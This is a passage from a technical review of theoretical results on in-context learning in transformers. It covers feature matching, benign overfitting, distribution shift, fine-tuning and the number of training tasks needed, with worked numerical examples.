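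Because the lengths are equal, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The pattern (μ₁ + μ₂)/√2 qualifies because its coefficients sum to about 1.41. The patterns (μ₁ − μ₂)/√2 and −μ₁ do not qualify because their coefficients sum to 0 and −1, respectively.

This condition probably comes from the ReLU layer. The input part of each large neuron points along the average of the old patterns, and its inner product with μ′ is β²/K times the coefficient sum. If the sum is at least 1, a new pattern activates the neurons at least as strongly as an old one. If the sum is smaller, the inputs to some neurons that should respond may fall below zero, and the ReLU would then set their outputs to zero.

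The researchers tested the condition on a small version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, with three layers and two heads. They trained it on 24 of the 30 tasks for K = 6, leaving out six that reverse the labels of training tasks. At test time they used three new patterns, two of which had coefficient sums of 1.41. The third was

μ′₁ = 0.3μ₁ − 0.3μ₂ + aμ₅ + bμ₆, with a² + b² = 0.82

so that its coefficient sum was a + b. The classification error stayed below 0.01 when this sum was at least 1, and rose when it was smaller. The boundary can be very fine. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 the sum is exactly 1, and changing b to −0.1 lowers it to 0.8, although the pattern itself has barely moved.

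The paper presents this as evidence that the condition is necessary, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient, and the experiment varied only one pattern. The condition also isn't a general rule for softmax attention. Deng and colleagues find that, without a ReLU layer, attention to the correct feature weakens as a new feature approaches the average of the old ones, which is where the coefficient sum is largest.

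### How much depends on the assumptions

The strongest assumption about the data is that the patterns are perpendicular. At most d patterns can be perpendicular in d dimensions, whereas a language model's vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of its vectors. The assumption also makes matching easy, because different relevant patterns have no overlap. The 2025 proof by Li and colleagues assumes only well-separated features, but its model has no ReLU layer, and it requires prompts with at least order K³ examples, or about a million for K = 100.

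The starting weights also help. The parts of the key and query matrices that act on the inputs both start as a small number δ times the identity matrix, so an example's score is δ² times its inner product with the query. This gives matching examples higher scores even before training. With δ = 0.2, the largest value allowed, and β = 3, as in the experiments, a matching example starts with about 1.4 times the weight of a non-matching one. Training increases this ratio until the matching examples dominate. The layer studied by Huang and colleagues learns to match from scores of zero, which suggests that the initial advantage isn't essential, but their proof is for a model without ReLU neurons.

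Because the output signs are fixed, a neuron's contribution to the output can't change sign during training. The proof relies on a constant share of neurons that are active at the start, and shows that they stay active and keep growing in the same directions. If the output weights were also trained, the proof would have to rule out sign changes. The GPT-2 experiment offers some reassurance about the architecture, since the same condition on coefficient sums predicted the model's errors, but its inputs still consisted of perpendicular patterns.

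### Features shared by all tasks

A nonlinear layer extends the range of tasks a transformer can solve when the labels depend on the inputs in a nonlinear way that all tasks share. In *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) put the feed-forward layer before linear attention. In a deep transformer, every attention layer after the first also has a feed-forward layer before it. Kim and Suzuki's feed-forward layer turns each input x into a list of features h(x), and attention works with h(x) instead of x. Every task has the form y = w·f(x), where the feature map f is the same for all tasks and w changes from prompt to prompt. The network must learn f during training and infer w from the examples in the prompt.

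For example, let x be a number drawn from N(0, 1), and let the shared features be sin x and cos x. The tasks are all the waves A sin(x + φ), with any height A and any shift φ. Linear attention applied to x itself predicts 0 for the task cos x, because the best linear fit to cos x through the origin is flat. A network that has learned the two features solves this task and every other wave of the same frequency, however large A is.

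Kim and Suzuki also show that the error on an arbitrary new task is, up to constant factors, at most the remaining training loss plus the squared distance between the task and the nearest combination of the learned features. In the example, the nearest combination to sin 2x is about 0.69 sin x, which leaves 59% of the variance unexplained. As for plain linear attention, the limit is the best linear fit, but here the fit is linear in the learned features.

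The proof that training can find f makes three idealised assumptions: prompts are infinitely long, the feed-forward layer is infinitely wide, and the attention weights adjust so fast that they are always optimal for the current features. Under these conditions, the only local minima of the loss are global minima, where h equals f up to an invertible linear transformation. All other resting points are saddles, where the loss is at least half the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance. For sin x and cos x, this threshold is 0.216, which equals the loss of a network that has learned cos x and nothing about sin x. Once the loss falls below the threshold, the only resting points left are the global minima.

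Kim and Suzuki argue that gradient flow avoids the saddles from almost every starting point, but note that "almost every" is hard to make precise for infinitely many neurons. Their explicit convergence rates require a modified training method, which replaces some neurons with random ones when necessary. Their experiments used 500 neurons, 20-dimensional inputs and five features. Training both layers together gave loss curves similar to those of the idealised version with optimal attention, which supports the third simplification. The error on one task outside the theory, predicting the length of the feature vector, dropped sharply once the network had learned the features.

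*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) proves a related result for single-index tasks, in which the label depends only on the input's position along one direction. A nonlinear layer trained by gradient descent finds the low-dimensional space containing all the tasks' directions, and attention then fits the curve relating that position to the label. If this space has far fewer dimensions than the inputs, the network has an advantage over kernel regression or a neural network trained only on the test prompt, because those methods must search all d input dimensions.

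The position of the nonlinearity strongly affects how many examples a prompt must contain. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two networks on tasks of the form y = σ(a·x/√d) plus noise, where the direction a changes between tasks and the curve σ stays fixed. One network applies a fixed nonlinear map to the inputs before linear attention. The other applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then a trained nonlinear function to the output.

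The network with the fixed map needs order d² examples to recover the quadratic part of σ and order d³ for the cubic part, because it has to estimate a separate coefficient for every feature. In 100 dimensions, the map has 5,049 quadratic features and 171,600 cubic ones. The network with the nonlinearity after attention needs only order d examples to recover all of σ. Its attention layer estimates the direction a from the average of yx, and the final function, which training has fitted to σ, then computes the prediction.

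Gu and colleagues prove these orders for unlimited training data and tasks. Their predictions for finite amounts come from a non-rigorous method of statistical physics and agreed closely with simulations. They also train the attention layer first and the final function afterwards, so the result doesn't describe joint training. The saving requires the curve σ to have a linear component, since for a curve like z² − 1 the average of yx is zero and gives no information about a. It also requires σ to be the same in every task, because the network stores σ in its weights. The network would apply the wrong final function to a test task with a different curve, even if attention estimated the task's direction perfectly.

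### Prompts too short to determine the task

The matching rule fails if no example shares the query's pattern. *In-Context Learning with Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts that label only a few of the possible inputs. The inputs form a fixed dictionary v₁, …, v_K, and every prompt gives noisy labels for the first N. The network must predict the labels of all K. As in Kim and Suzuki's model, each task is a random combination λ of m fixed nonlinear functions, so the label of v_k is λ·f(v_k) plus noise. The network uses only softmax attention, without Kim and Suzuki's feed-forward layer. Each of its H heads has its own score matrix and a trained output weight for every input in the dictionary.

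For example, let m = 2 and suppose that v₁, v₂ and v₃ have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Without noise, the label of v₃ is always y₁ − y₂. A single softmax head can't compute this, because its attention weights are all positive and it multiplies them by the same output weight, so y₁ and y₂ enter with the same sign. Two heads can compute it if one attends to v₁ and has output weight 1, and the other attends to v₂ and has output weight −1.

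Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the population loss finds such weights. The gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step if there are at least as many heads as labelled examples, the score matrices start with random normal entries, and the labelled inputs all differ in at least one coordinate. The inputs don't need to be perpendicular. In a simulation with N = 30, the loss stopped falling far above its minimum with fewer than 30 heads, kept falling with 30, and diverged with 400. A four-layer transformer didn't need as many heads.

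After training, the network predicts the missing labels by ridge regression on the m functions. When N is smaller than m, many values of λ fit the labels equally well, and ridge regression picks a small one because of its penalty. Suppose the example above had a third function that is zero on v₁ and v₂. The labels in the prompt then don't depend on its coefficient, and the network treats the coefficient as zero. On a new input with features (1, −1, 1), the network predicts y₁ − y₂ and omits the third term. No method could do better on average, since that coefficient has a mean of zero in the training distribution.

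Training sets the strength of the penalty. The noise in a label has variance τ‖λ‖², where τ is the noise level of each function, and this variance averages mτ over the training tasks. The network always applies the penalty suited to that average. Yang and colleagues compare the network with a ridge regression whose penalty is proportional to N instead of m, which they regard as the best choice for a given prompt. By this standard, the network shrinks its estimate too much when N < m and too little when N > m. Simulations with m = 100 and 50 to 150 examples were consistent with this, and the gap was smallest near N = 100.

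The guarantee holds for any λ of bounded size, including values that never occurred in training. In a test with a shifted and wider distribution of λ, the error fell in the same way as on familiar tasks, though it remained higher. The claim that the network generalises to unseen examples covers only inputs that are missing from the prompt but belong to the dictionary, and training included the labels of these inputs in every task. In effect, the network stores an N-by-K table of coefficients that converts the N given labels into K predictions. It never learns to evaluate the nonlinear functions themselves, so it cannot handle an input from outside the dictionary, whereas Kim and Suzuki's feed-forward layer computes features for any x.

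### Fitting wrong labels and still generalising

A network that copies labels from its prompt also copies the wrong ones. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, show that this need not harm predictions for new inputs. They use the reduced linear attention layer from the first section, fix its value weight, and train only the score matrix W. The only nonlinear step is the last one, which takes the sign of the output as the predicted class. Each task has two clusters of inputs, labelled +1 and −1, which scatter with normal noise around the centres μ and −μ. The direction of μ is random, and its length in training is R.

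Once every training query has the correct sign, larger weights always lower the logistic loss further, so gradient descent never converges to a fixed W. But the direction of W converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest matrix that gives every training query a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Frei and Vardi show that when the noise has variance 1 in every direction, this matrix is close enough to a multiple of the identity for their bounds to hold. A number of training tasks proportional to d is enough, and order √d can be enough if the test clusters are far apart and the test prompts are long. Each training prompt needs only one labelled example, but the training clusters must be very well separated, with R well above √d.

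*On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2024) proves that, with unlimited training tasks and two or more classes, gradient descent converges to a global minimum, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step. The final matrix is proportional to the sum of the inverse noise covariance and a correction term.

Test prompts can be harder than training prompts. The length R̃ of μ can be much smaller than R, and a share p of the labels can be wrong, whereas training had no wrong labels. For example, treat W as the identity matrix and take d = 10,000 and a prompt in which 4 of the 20 examples have the wrong label. If the query repeats one of those four, its inner product with itself is about d + R̃², which counts towards the wrong label. The other 19 examples contribute about 13R̃² towards the correct label, because 16 of them are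 labelled correctly and 3 are not. A new query has no copy in the prompt, so its total is about 12R̃² towards the correct label. Random fluctuations add or subtract roughly 450 to 700.

| distance R̃ | repeated query: total for its wrong label | new query: total for the correct label |
|--|--|--|
| 5 | 9,700 | 300 |
| 20 | 5,200 | 4,800 |
| 40 | −9,200 | 19,200 |

With R̃ = 5, the network repeats the wrong label and classifies only about 75% of new queries correctly. With R̃ = 40, the other examples outweigh the wrong label, so the network doesn't repeat it. With R̃ = 20, the network reproduces every label in the prompt, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. For a fixed, sufficiently large number of examples and growing d, Frei and Vardi prove that it occurs when R̃ grows faster than d^(1/4) but slower than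 d^(1/2). The theorem describes training that continues forever, but networks trained for 300 steps showed the same three regimes.

Benign overfitting needs many more dimensions than examples, so that each input has a large inner product with itself and only small ones with the other inputs. Frei and Vardi leave open what happens if the training prompts also contain wrong labels. A maximum-margin matrix may not exist in that case. If it does, it would have to fit the wrong answers to the training queries, so their proof would no longer show that the network generalises.

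## Proofs about test prompts that differ from the training prompts

A trained layer applies the same weights to every prompt, so anything they encode about the training data also affects predictions on other data. In linear attention, the final weights contain Γ⁻¹, which is close to the inverse of the covariance Λ of the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues derived these weights and worked out what happens when the tasks, the query or the inputs differ from those in training.

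### Changing the tasks, the query or the inputs

All three cases follow from the layer's prediction on a noiseless linear task,

ŷ = x_queryᵀ Γ⁻¹ Λ̂ w

where Λ̂ is the covariance estimated from the inputs in the test prompt. Suppose that the training prompts were long, so that Γ⁻¹ is close to Λ⁻¹.

Under task shift, w comes from a new distribution but the inputs come from the same one as in training. In a long test prompt, Λ̂ is close to Λ and cancels Λ⁻¹, which leaves x_query·w. This holds whatever distribution w comes from, so the layer tolerates task shift.

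The cancellation doesn't involve the query either, so the layer also tolerates query shift. If the query is ten times as long, the prediction is ten times as large, and so is the correct label. But both the training prompts and the test prompts must be long. If Λ = I and the query is perpendicular to every input in a short test prompt, all the scores are zero and the layer predicts 0. If the training prompts are short, as in the earlier example with input variances of 1 and 0.01 and N = 30, the layer scales the low-variance component of w by only 0.23. This hardly matters for queries like those in training, but if the queries vary mostly along the second entry, most predictions will be less than a quarter of the correct label.

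Under covariate shift, Γ⁻¹ no longer cancels Λ̂, because Λ̂ approaches the covariance of the test inputs while Γ⁻¹ stays fixed. If the training inputs have covariance I and the test inputs have covariance 4I, a long prompt gives Λ̂ ≈ 4I, and the predictions are four times too large. If the correct label is 5, the layer predicts about 20, and adding examples brings the prediction closer to 20. Its average squared error is (4 − 1)² = 9 times the label variance, so always predicting 0 would be much more accurate. Least squares doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use a stored inverse covariance.

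This also explains why tripling the inputs does more harm than tripling the task vector w. The layer uses only the average of yᵢxᵢ from the examples. Tripling w correctly triples this average, but tripling the inputs multiplies it by nine, because each input appears in yᵢxᵢ twice, once directly and once through its label.

Covariate shift can make predictions worse even when the total variance stays the same. If the two input entries have variances 4 and 1 in training but 1 and 4 at test time, then for the task w = (1, 1), the layer predicts as if w were (0.25, 4).

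### Training on varied inputs

An obvious remedy is to vary the input covariance during training. Zhang and colleagues drew a new diagonal covariance matrix for every prompt and proved that gradient flow still converges to a global minimum, under similar conditions on the starting weights. But the layer still has only one matrix to apply to all prompts. If every input entry's variance λ comes independently from the same distribution, and the prompts are very long, this matrix is the identity multiplied by

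(average of λ²) / (average of λ³)

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the factor is 2/6, or one third. Along a direction with variance λ, the layer predicts λ/3 of the correct value, so its prediction is correct only if λ = 3. Only about 5% of variances from this distribution exceed 3. Training converges to this low factor because the prompts with the highest variances produce by far the largest errors.

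Varied training lowers the average squared error on prompts from this distribution to one third of the label variance, compared with three times the label variance for a layer trained only on covariance I. Longer prompts cannot reduce this error further, but least squares would have no error.

Zhang and colleagues also trained larger nonlinear transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional regression. A model trained only on inputs with identity covariance handled random covariances of the same average size, but it failed when they were four or nine times as large. Training on random covariances helped at high variance, though the model still did worse than least squares at nine times the training scale. These transformers must therefore adapt to the prompt's inputs in a way that one linear layer cannot, but only within a limited range.

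Their error also rose sharply when test prompts were longer than training prompts. The researchers suspect the cause is the position encodings, trainable vectors that mark each place in the sequence. Training never updates the encodings for places beyond the longest training prompt, so they keep their random starting values.

### Training tasks confined to a subspace

The tolerance of task shift depends on an assumption about training, namely that the task vectors covered every direction equally. Suppose instead that d = 2, the inputs come from N(0, I), and every training task has the form w = (a, 0). The average of yᵢxᵢ then has two entries:

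a · (average of x₁²) and a · (average of x₁x₂)

The first entry is close to a. The second is pure noise, since it comes from chance correlations between the two input entries. Using it would only add error, so the best key-query matrix ignores it and approaches

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|--|--|--|
| row 1 | 1 | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 |

as the training prompts grow longer. For the test task w = (1, 1), a long prompt gives an average near (1, 1), but the layer keeps only (1, 0). For the query (3, 1) it predicts 3 instead of 4. For the task w = (0, 1) it predicts 0 whatever the query, although two examples would normally be enough for least squares to find w exactly.

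If the training tasks vary a little in the second direction, the result depends on the length of the training prompts. The reasoning that produced Γ⁻¹ now gives, for a direction in which the task vectors have variance s, the factor

s / [ (1 + 1/N)s + T/N ]

where T is the total variance of the task vectors. With variances 1 and 0.01 and N = 100, the layer scales the second component of w by about 0.5. With N = 10,000 it scales it by 0.99. A direction that never occurs in training has s = 0, so its factor is zero for every N.

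Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, prove the corresponding result for any number of dimensions. The training tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace, and the test tasks lie in another, tilted from the first by an angle θ in every direction. With very long prompts, the error of the best linear attention layer is r·sin²θ plus the label noise. The label variance without noise is r, so the layer fails to explain a fraction sin²θ of it, which is 25% at 30° and 100% at 90°. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on such tasks had nearly the same errors, so the limit isn't specific to linear attention.

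In this setting, the error never exceeds that of answering 0, because the layer only leaves out part of the task. Confining the training *inputs* to a subspace can cause larger errors. Suppose the two input entries have variances 1 and 0.01 in training, and the variances are swapped at test time. The stored inverse covariance multiplies the second direction by 100 to compensate for its low training variance, so predictions for tasks along that direction are 100 times too large. Kwon and colleagues show that the error grows as 1/ε² as the training variance ε of the low-variance direction shrinks.

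*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses the cases between full and missing coverage. In its model of linear attention, training and test tasks can each have any covariance, and a measure of how well they align determines the error. The same measure predicted the errors of nonlinear transformers. The paper also shows that training on the test distribution is not always best. A mismatch can help only if training data are limited or the training and test prompts differ in length, because otherwise training would minimise the test error directly.

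### Several subspaces and their combined span

The layer no longer fails if the training tasks come from several subspaces that together cover the missing directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose half of the training tasks have the form (a, 0) and the other half have the form (0, b). The layer now solves the task (1, 1), even though it still never occurs in training.

Linear attention's prediction is linear in w, so its average squared error depends only on the variances and covariances of the entries of w. For the two-line mixture, these form half the identity matrix. Halving all the task variances doesn't change the best weights, so the best weights for the mixture are the same as those for tasks from all directions.

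Kwon and colleagues (2025) prove this for K perpendicular subspaces of dimension r that are equally common in training. If the test prompts are at least as long as the training prompts and the labels contain no noise, their bound implies that the error on any task subspace they consider within the combined span is at most

(Kr + 1) / (N + Kr + 1)

of the label variance. For two five-dimensional subspaces, this is 5.2% at N = 200 and 0.5% at N = 2,000. A layer trained on every direction of a ten-dimensional space has the same error when test and training prompts are equally long, so it costs nothing to see the subspaces only one at a time.

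The argument relies on predictions that are linear in w, so little about softmax transformers follows from it. Experiments with GPT-2 models are more informative about them. After training on two five-dimensional subspaces, the models' error fell close to zero on long prompts at every angle between the two. The pattern also held for nonlinear functions of one number x. A model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) did worse as the test function moved away from them. Another model was trained on multiples of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx) but never on mixtures of them, and it had low error on the mixtures too.

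Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, add that the layer generalizes fully only within the combined span of the training tasks. If the test tasks lie at an angle θ to that span, the layer again loses a share sin²θ of the label variance, and GPT-2 models behaved the same way. They conclude that apparent success outside the training distribution occurs because the test tasks lie within the span of the training tasks. This fits their experiments, but lying within the span does not guarantee success in a deeper transformer. Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on task vectors from narrow caps, and the transformers failed outside the cap they were trained on even though each cap spanned all ten dimensions.

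These theorems describe the best possible weights, but the 2026 paper also derives gradient flow equations for training. In these equations, any direction that never occurs in the tasks keeps its small starting weight, so it has almost no effect on the layer's output. The paper also finds that training is faster when tasks come from two partly overlapping subspaces. Shared directions have twice the task variance of the others, and their weights grow first. This raises the value weight common to all directions, so the remaining weights follow quickly. Compared with drawing tasks from the whole span at once, this shortens the initial plateau by up to about 17%, and the gain is greatest when roughly one direction in eleven is shared. The calculation assumes a particular relation between the sizes of the two groups of weights, and simulations supported this assumption.

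A layer trained on one subspace can learn another later. In the two-dimensional example, the key-query matrix needs only an extra 1 in its bottom right corner, which is a change of rank one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models with less compute, makes changes of this kind while leaving the original weights fixed. Kwon and colleagues prove that a change of rank r is enough to add a second r-dimensional subspace. In five runs, gradient descent on tasks from the combined span found the directions they had calculated.

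### Softmax attention on shifted features

Deng and colleagues study how covariate shift affects the softmax layer that learns to find matching examples. Training uses K perpendicular unit features v₁, …, v_K, and testing uses another such set, u₁, …, u_K. Each feature appears equally often in the prompt.

At the end of training, a matching example's score exceeds that of a non-matching one by some gap G. Let v̄ be the sum of the training features divided by √K, which is a unit vector, and let P project a vector onto the span of the training features. When the query is u_k, an example with feature uₙ has the score

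G · [ Puₙ·Pu_k − (uₙ·v̄)(u_k·v̄) ]

The first term depends on the angles between the training and test features. Any part of a test feature outside the training span is lost.

For example, suppose each test feature is the corresponding training feature rotated by an angle θ towards its own new direction outside the span. This multiplies all scores by cos²θ. The table shows the result for K = 4 when training stops at a total loss of 0.01, which gives G ≈ 3.07. Errors are fractions of the label variance.

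| rotation θ | attention on the correct feature | error |
|--|--|--|
| 0° | 88% | 2% |
| 30° | 77% | 7% |
| 45° | 61% | 21% |
| 60° | 42% | 45% |
| 90° | 25% | 75% |

At a rotation of 90°, the layer does no better than chance because the scores are exactly zero, and longer training would not change this. Longer training does reduce the error at smaller rotations, because it widens the gap between scores, which the softmax then amplifies. Training to a loss of 0.0001 would reduce the error at 45° from 21% to about 3.5%.

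The second term in the formula causes failures even within the training span. Softmax weights don't change if every score rises by the same amount, so training doesn't change the sum of each query's scores over the K training features. The scores start at zero, so this sum stays at zero and the layer learns nothing about the direction v̄.

With K = 4, the following test features are perpendicular and span exactly the same space as the training features:

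| test feature | combination of training features | attention when it is the query |
|--|--|--|
| u₁ | (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/2 | 25% |
| u₂ | (v₁ + v₂ − v₃ − v₄)/2 | 88% |
| u₃ | (v₁ − v₂ + v₃ − v₄)/2 | 88% |
| u₄ | (v₁ − v₂ − v₃ + v₄)/2 | 88% |

The layer handles u₂, u₃ and u₄ as well as it handles the original features, but it can only guess on u₁, which equals v̄. The span alone therefore does not predict success here, although it did for the linear attention tasks.

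When Deng and colleagues rotated the features in experiments on small standard transformers, the error rose steadily for some rotations and had two peaks for others. The formula can account for the two peaks, since cos²θ is the same for a feature and its exact opposite. They found both patterns again when they rotated the internal vectors of BERT, an older language model from Google, during a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. This is weaker evidence about in-context learning, because BERT's input contained no solved examples.

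### Fine-tuning on the new features

Further training on the new features can remove these errors, but it also changes the key-query matrix that the old features rely on. Deng and colleagues work out the effect when each new feature u_k overlaps only with its old counterpart v_k. The overlap γ_k = u_k·v_k is 1 if the feature is unchanged, 0 if u_k and v_k are perpendicular, and −1 if u_k points in the opposite direction to v_k.

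Fine-tuning raises the score of each new feature u_k with itself by some amount Δ_k, and changes the score of each wrong feature uₙ by −Λₙ,k. Typically Λₙ,k is positive, so the wrong score falls. The old features receive only a part of these changes:

- The score of v_k with itself rises by γ_k² Δ_k, which is never negative.
- The score of a wrong feature vₙ, when the query is v_k, changes by −γ_kγₙ Λₙ,k.

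If γ_k and γₙ have the same sign, the wrong score falls and the layer gets better at the old feature. If they have opposite signs, the wrong score rises too, possibly faster than the correct one. If γ_k = 0, fine-tuning doesn't affect queries with v_k.

For two features, the equations can be solved for small learning rates. Suppose the first feature stays unchanged, so that γ₁ = 1, and both training and fine-tuning stop at a loss of 0.01. Before fine-tuning, the error on each old feature is 2.0% of the label variance. Afterwards it is:

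| γ₂ | error on v₁ | error on v₂ | average |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| −0.75 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

With γ₂ = −0.1, the layer gets worse at v₂ but better on average, so the damage wouldn't show in an overall score. With γ₂ = −0.75, it gets worse on average too. The simulations by Deng and colleagues show the same overall pattern, with harm when γ₂ is close to −1 and improvement when it is slightly negative or positive. Some of the improvement has little to do with the new features, because the original training stopped at a fixed error and further training on the old features would also have reduced it.

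Experiments on models the theory does not cover only partly matched its predictions. Fine-tuning BERT's last layer on rotated vectors harmed the original task most clearly for rotations near 180° and least for those near 90°, as expected. But in a standard one-layer transformer with two features, performance on the old features got worse at overlaps of both −0.75 and 0.75, although the theory predicts an improvement when the overlap is positive.

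Deng and colleagues keep the value weights fixed, so all the forgetting in their model comes from changes to the key-query matrix. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning all the weights in linear attention can harm the layer's ability to learn from examples, while updating only the value matrix preserves it.

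## Calculations of how many training tasks are needed

Most of the convergence proofs assume that every training prompt uses a fresh task. If training reuses a finite set of tasks instead, a network can also reach a low loss by memorising the tasks, recognising which one a prompt comes from, and using it to answer. This method fails on tasks outside the set. Researchers have calculated how many tasks and prompts a linear attention network needs in training before it handles new tasks as well as the training tasks.

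### Two ideal predictors

Suppose training uses k tasks, w₁, …, w_k, and the labels contain normal noise with variance σ². A statistician who knows these tasks, and knows that all are equally likely, makes the best possible prediction by averaging them, with more weight on tasks that fit the prompt better:

w_stored = Σ wⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²), where Eⱼ = Σ (yᵢ − wⱼ·xᵢ)²

This is called the discrete minimum mean squared error (dMMSE) estimator. If the tasks come from N(0, I) instead, the best prediction is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance:

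w_ridge = (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ

For example, let d = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and let the two stored tasks be w = 1 and w = −1. The inputs alternate between 1 and 2, and the noise in these labels happens to be zero. The table shows each predictor's estimate of w.

| examples | unseen task w = 0.5: averaging stored tasks | unseen task w = 0.5: ridge | stored task w = 1: averaging stored tasks | stored task w = 1: ridge |
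|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the unseen task, more examples only make the first predictor more certain of w = 1, which is wrong but fits the prompt better than w = −1. For the query x = 2, it predicts 2 instead of 1. On the stored task, the first predictor needs only one example and beats ridge regression. Imitating it can therefore lower the training loss of a network trained on few tasks, and only a test on new tasks reveals the resulting errors.

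### What linear attention learns from k tasks

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors of a linear attention layer on stored and new tasks. They trained the layer's single merged matrix on a fixed set of P prompts, each using one of the k tasks. All input directions have equal variance, with the scale set so that the labels have variance 1 before noise is added. Test prompts are as long as training prompts.

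The calculation lets d grow without limit while keeping N/d, k/d and P/d² fixed. Estimating a task vector with d entries takes a number of examples proportional to d. Learning how the tasks vary in d dimensions takes a number of tasks proportional to d. The merged matrix has about d² weights, so fitting it takes a number of prompts proportional to d².

This layer can't carry out either ideal predictor. It can only multiply the prompt's estimate of w by a fixed matrix. Let s be the variance of the k stored tasks along some direction, and let

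q = (1 + σ²) d/N

be the variance of the sampling noise in each entry of that estimate. With unlimited prompts, the trained layer multiplies the component of w in that direction by f = s/(s + q). As with training tasks confined to a subspace, the layer suppresses directions in which the stored tasks vary little.

The error formulas of Lu and colleagues then reduce to

- error on new tasks = σ² + average of [(1 − f)² + q f²]
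- error on stored tasks = σ² + average of q f

where the averages run over all directions. The term (1 − f)² comes from the part of a new task that the layer suppresses, q f² is the sampling noise that it lets through, and σ² is the noise in the query's own label.

If k is less than d, the stored tasks don't vary in d − k of the directions, so f is zero there. If k is a little larger than d, every direction has some variance, but the amounts differ greatly. For k = 2d, s ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9. The table gives the errors for N = 10d, no label noise and unlimited prompts.

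| number of tasks k | error on stored tasks | error on new tasks |
|--|--|--|
| 0.5d | 4.6% | 54.8% |
| d | 7.3% | 21.8% |
| 2d | 8.5% | 10.8% |
| 10d | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| unlimited | 9.1% | 9.1% |

As k grows, the error on stored tasks rises slightly because the layer can specialise less, while the error on new tasks falls steeply. Lu and colleagues measure memorisation by the gap between these errors, which is zero for ridge regression. When N and P/d² both become very large and there is no label noise, the gap approaches 1 − k/d for k below d and zero for k above d. This gives a phase transition at k = d, but the change is gradual at finite N. Experiments with trained transformers had already found a similar threshold.

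"Memorisation" here means only that the layer learns which directions the stored tasks span, and it can't identify an individual task. In the one-dimensional example above, the two stored tasks span the only direction, so linear attention would treat w = 0.5 much as ridge regression does.

The ideal memoriser needs far more training tasks than linear attention to do well on new ones. It can only answer a new task well if a stored task lies close to it, and the number of stored tasks needed to cover d dimensions grows exponentially with d. For long prompts and very large k, its gap shrinks as k^(−2/(d−1)), so halving the gap in 100 dimensions takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ times as many tasks. For linear attention, the gap shrinks as d/k, so doubling the number of tasks halves it.

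### Too few prompts, or too little noise in them

With a finite number of prompts, the weights also pick up random errors. If P is greater than d², these add to the error on new tasks

(1 + q) · (average of 1/(s + q)) · E · d²/(P − d²)

where E is the error on stored tasks with unlimited prompts. The last factor grows without limit as P falls towards d². At that point the layer has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including its noise, and doing so requires very large weights. With fewer prompts, many sets of weights fit the labels, and the smallest of them does less damage.

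The error therefore falls, rises to a peak and falls again as prompts are added, a pattern called double descent. With unlimited tasks, very long prompts and σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.20 at P = 0.9d², 1.01 at 0.99d² (the same as always answering 0), 0.11 at 1.1d² and 0.02 at 2d². A penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

When k is less than d, training on longer prompts can make the layer much worse at new tasks. Some directions then have s = 0, so the factor 1/(s + q) becomes 1/q there, which grows with the length of the training prompts. For k = d/2, P = 2d² and σ² = 0.01, the error on new tasks rises from 0.89 at N = 10d to 5.7 at N = 1,000d.

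In the directions that no stored task uses, a long training prompt contains only tiny chance fluctuations. The layer can multiply these by large weights to fit the noise in the training labels. A new task has a substantial component in those directions, and the same weights amplify it. Lu and colleagues point out that the unlimited growth depends on training without a penalty, and that a penalty scaled up with N could prevent it, but their simulations with a very small fixed penalty still followed the growing curve.

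### How well the calculation matches transformers

Some steps of the derivation rely on heuristic arguments about large random matrices, but simulations of the reduced layer in about 100 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas. The formulas describe only the end of training. Predictions are linear in the merged matrix, so minimising the loss is an ordinary regression problem, and the calculation evaluates its solution without following gradient descent.

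Lu and colleagues then trained fuller models with the Adam optimiser on fixed sets of prompts. These included linear attention with separate key, query and value matrices, softmax attention alone, and two or three blocks of softmax attention with feed-forward layers. All showed double descent. The number of prompts at which each model could just fit its training set grew as d to the power 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for two blocks and 2.08 for three. The theory predicts a power of 2, which matches the deeper models well and softmax attention alone less well.

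In the two-block model, the gap between new and stored tasks plotted against k/d looked similar for d = 20, 40 and 80, as the theory predicts. But the gap approached zero at k below d, so this transformer needed fewer tasks than linear attention. The calculation therefore gives the right scale for the number of tasks but not the exact threshold. Lu and colleagues doubt that double descent would appear in language models, which rarely see the same text twice in training.

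*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* shows that more varied training tasks can improve or worsen performance on test tasks from a different distribution.

### Training that never repeats a task

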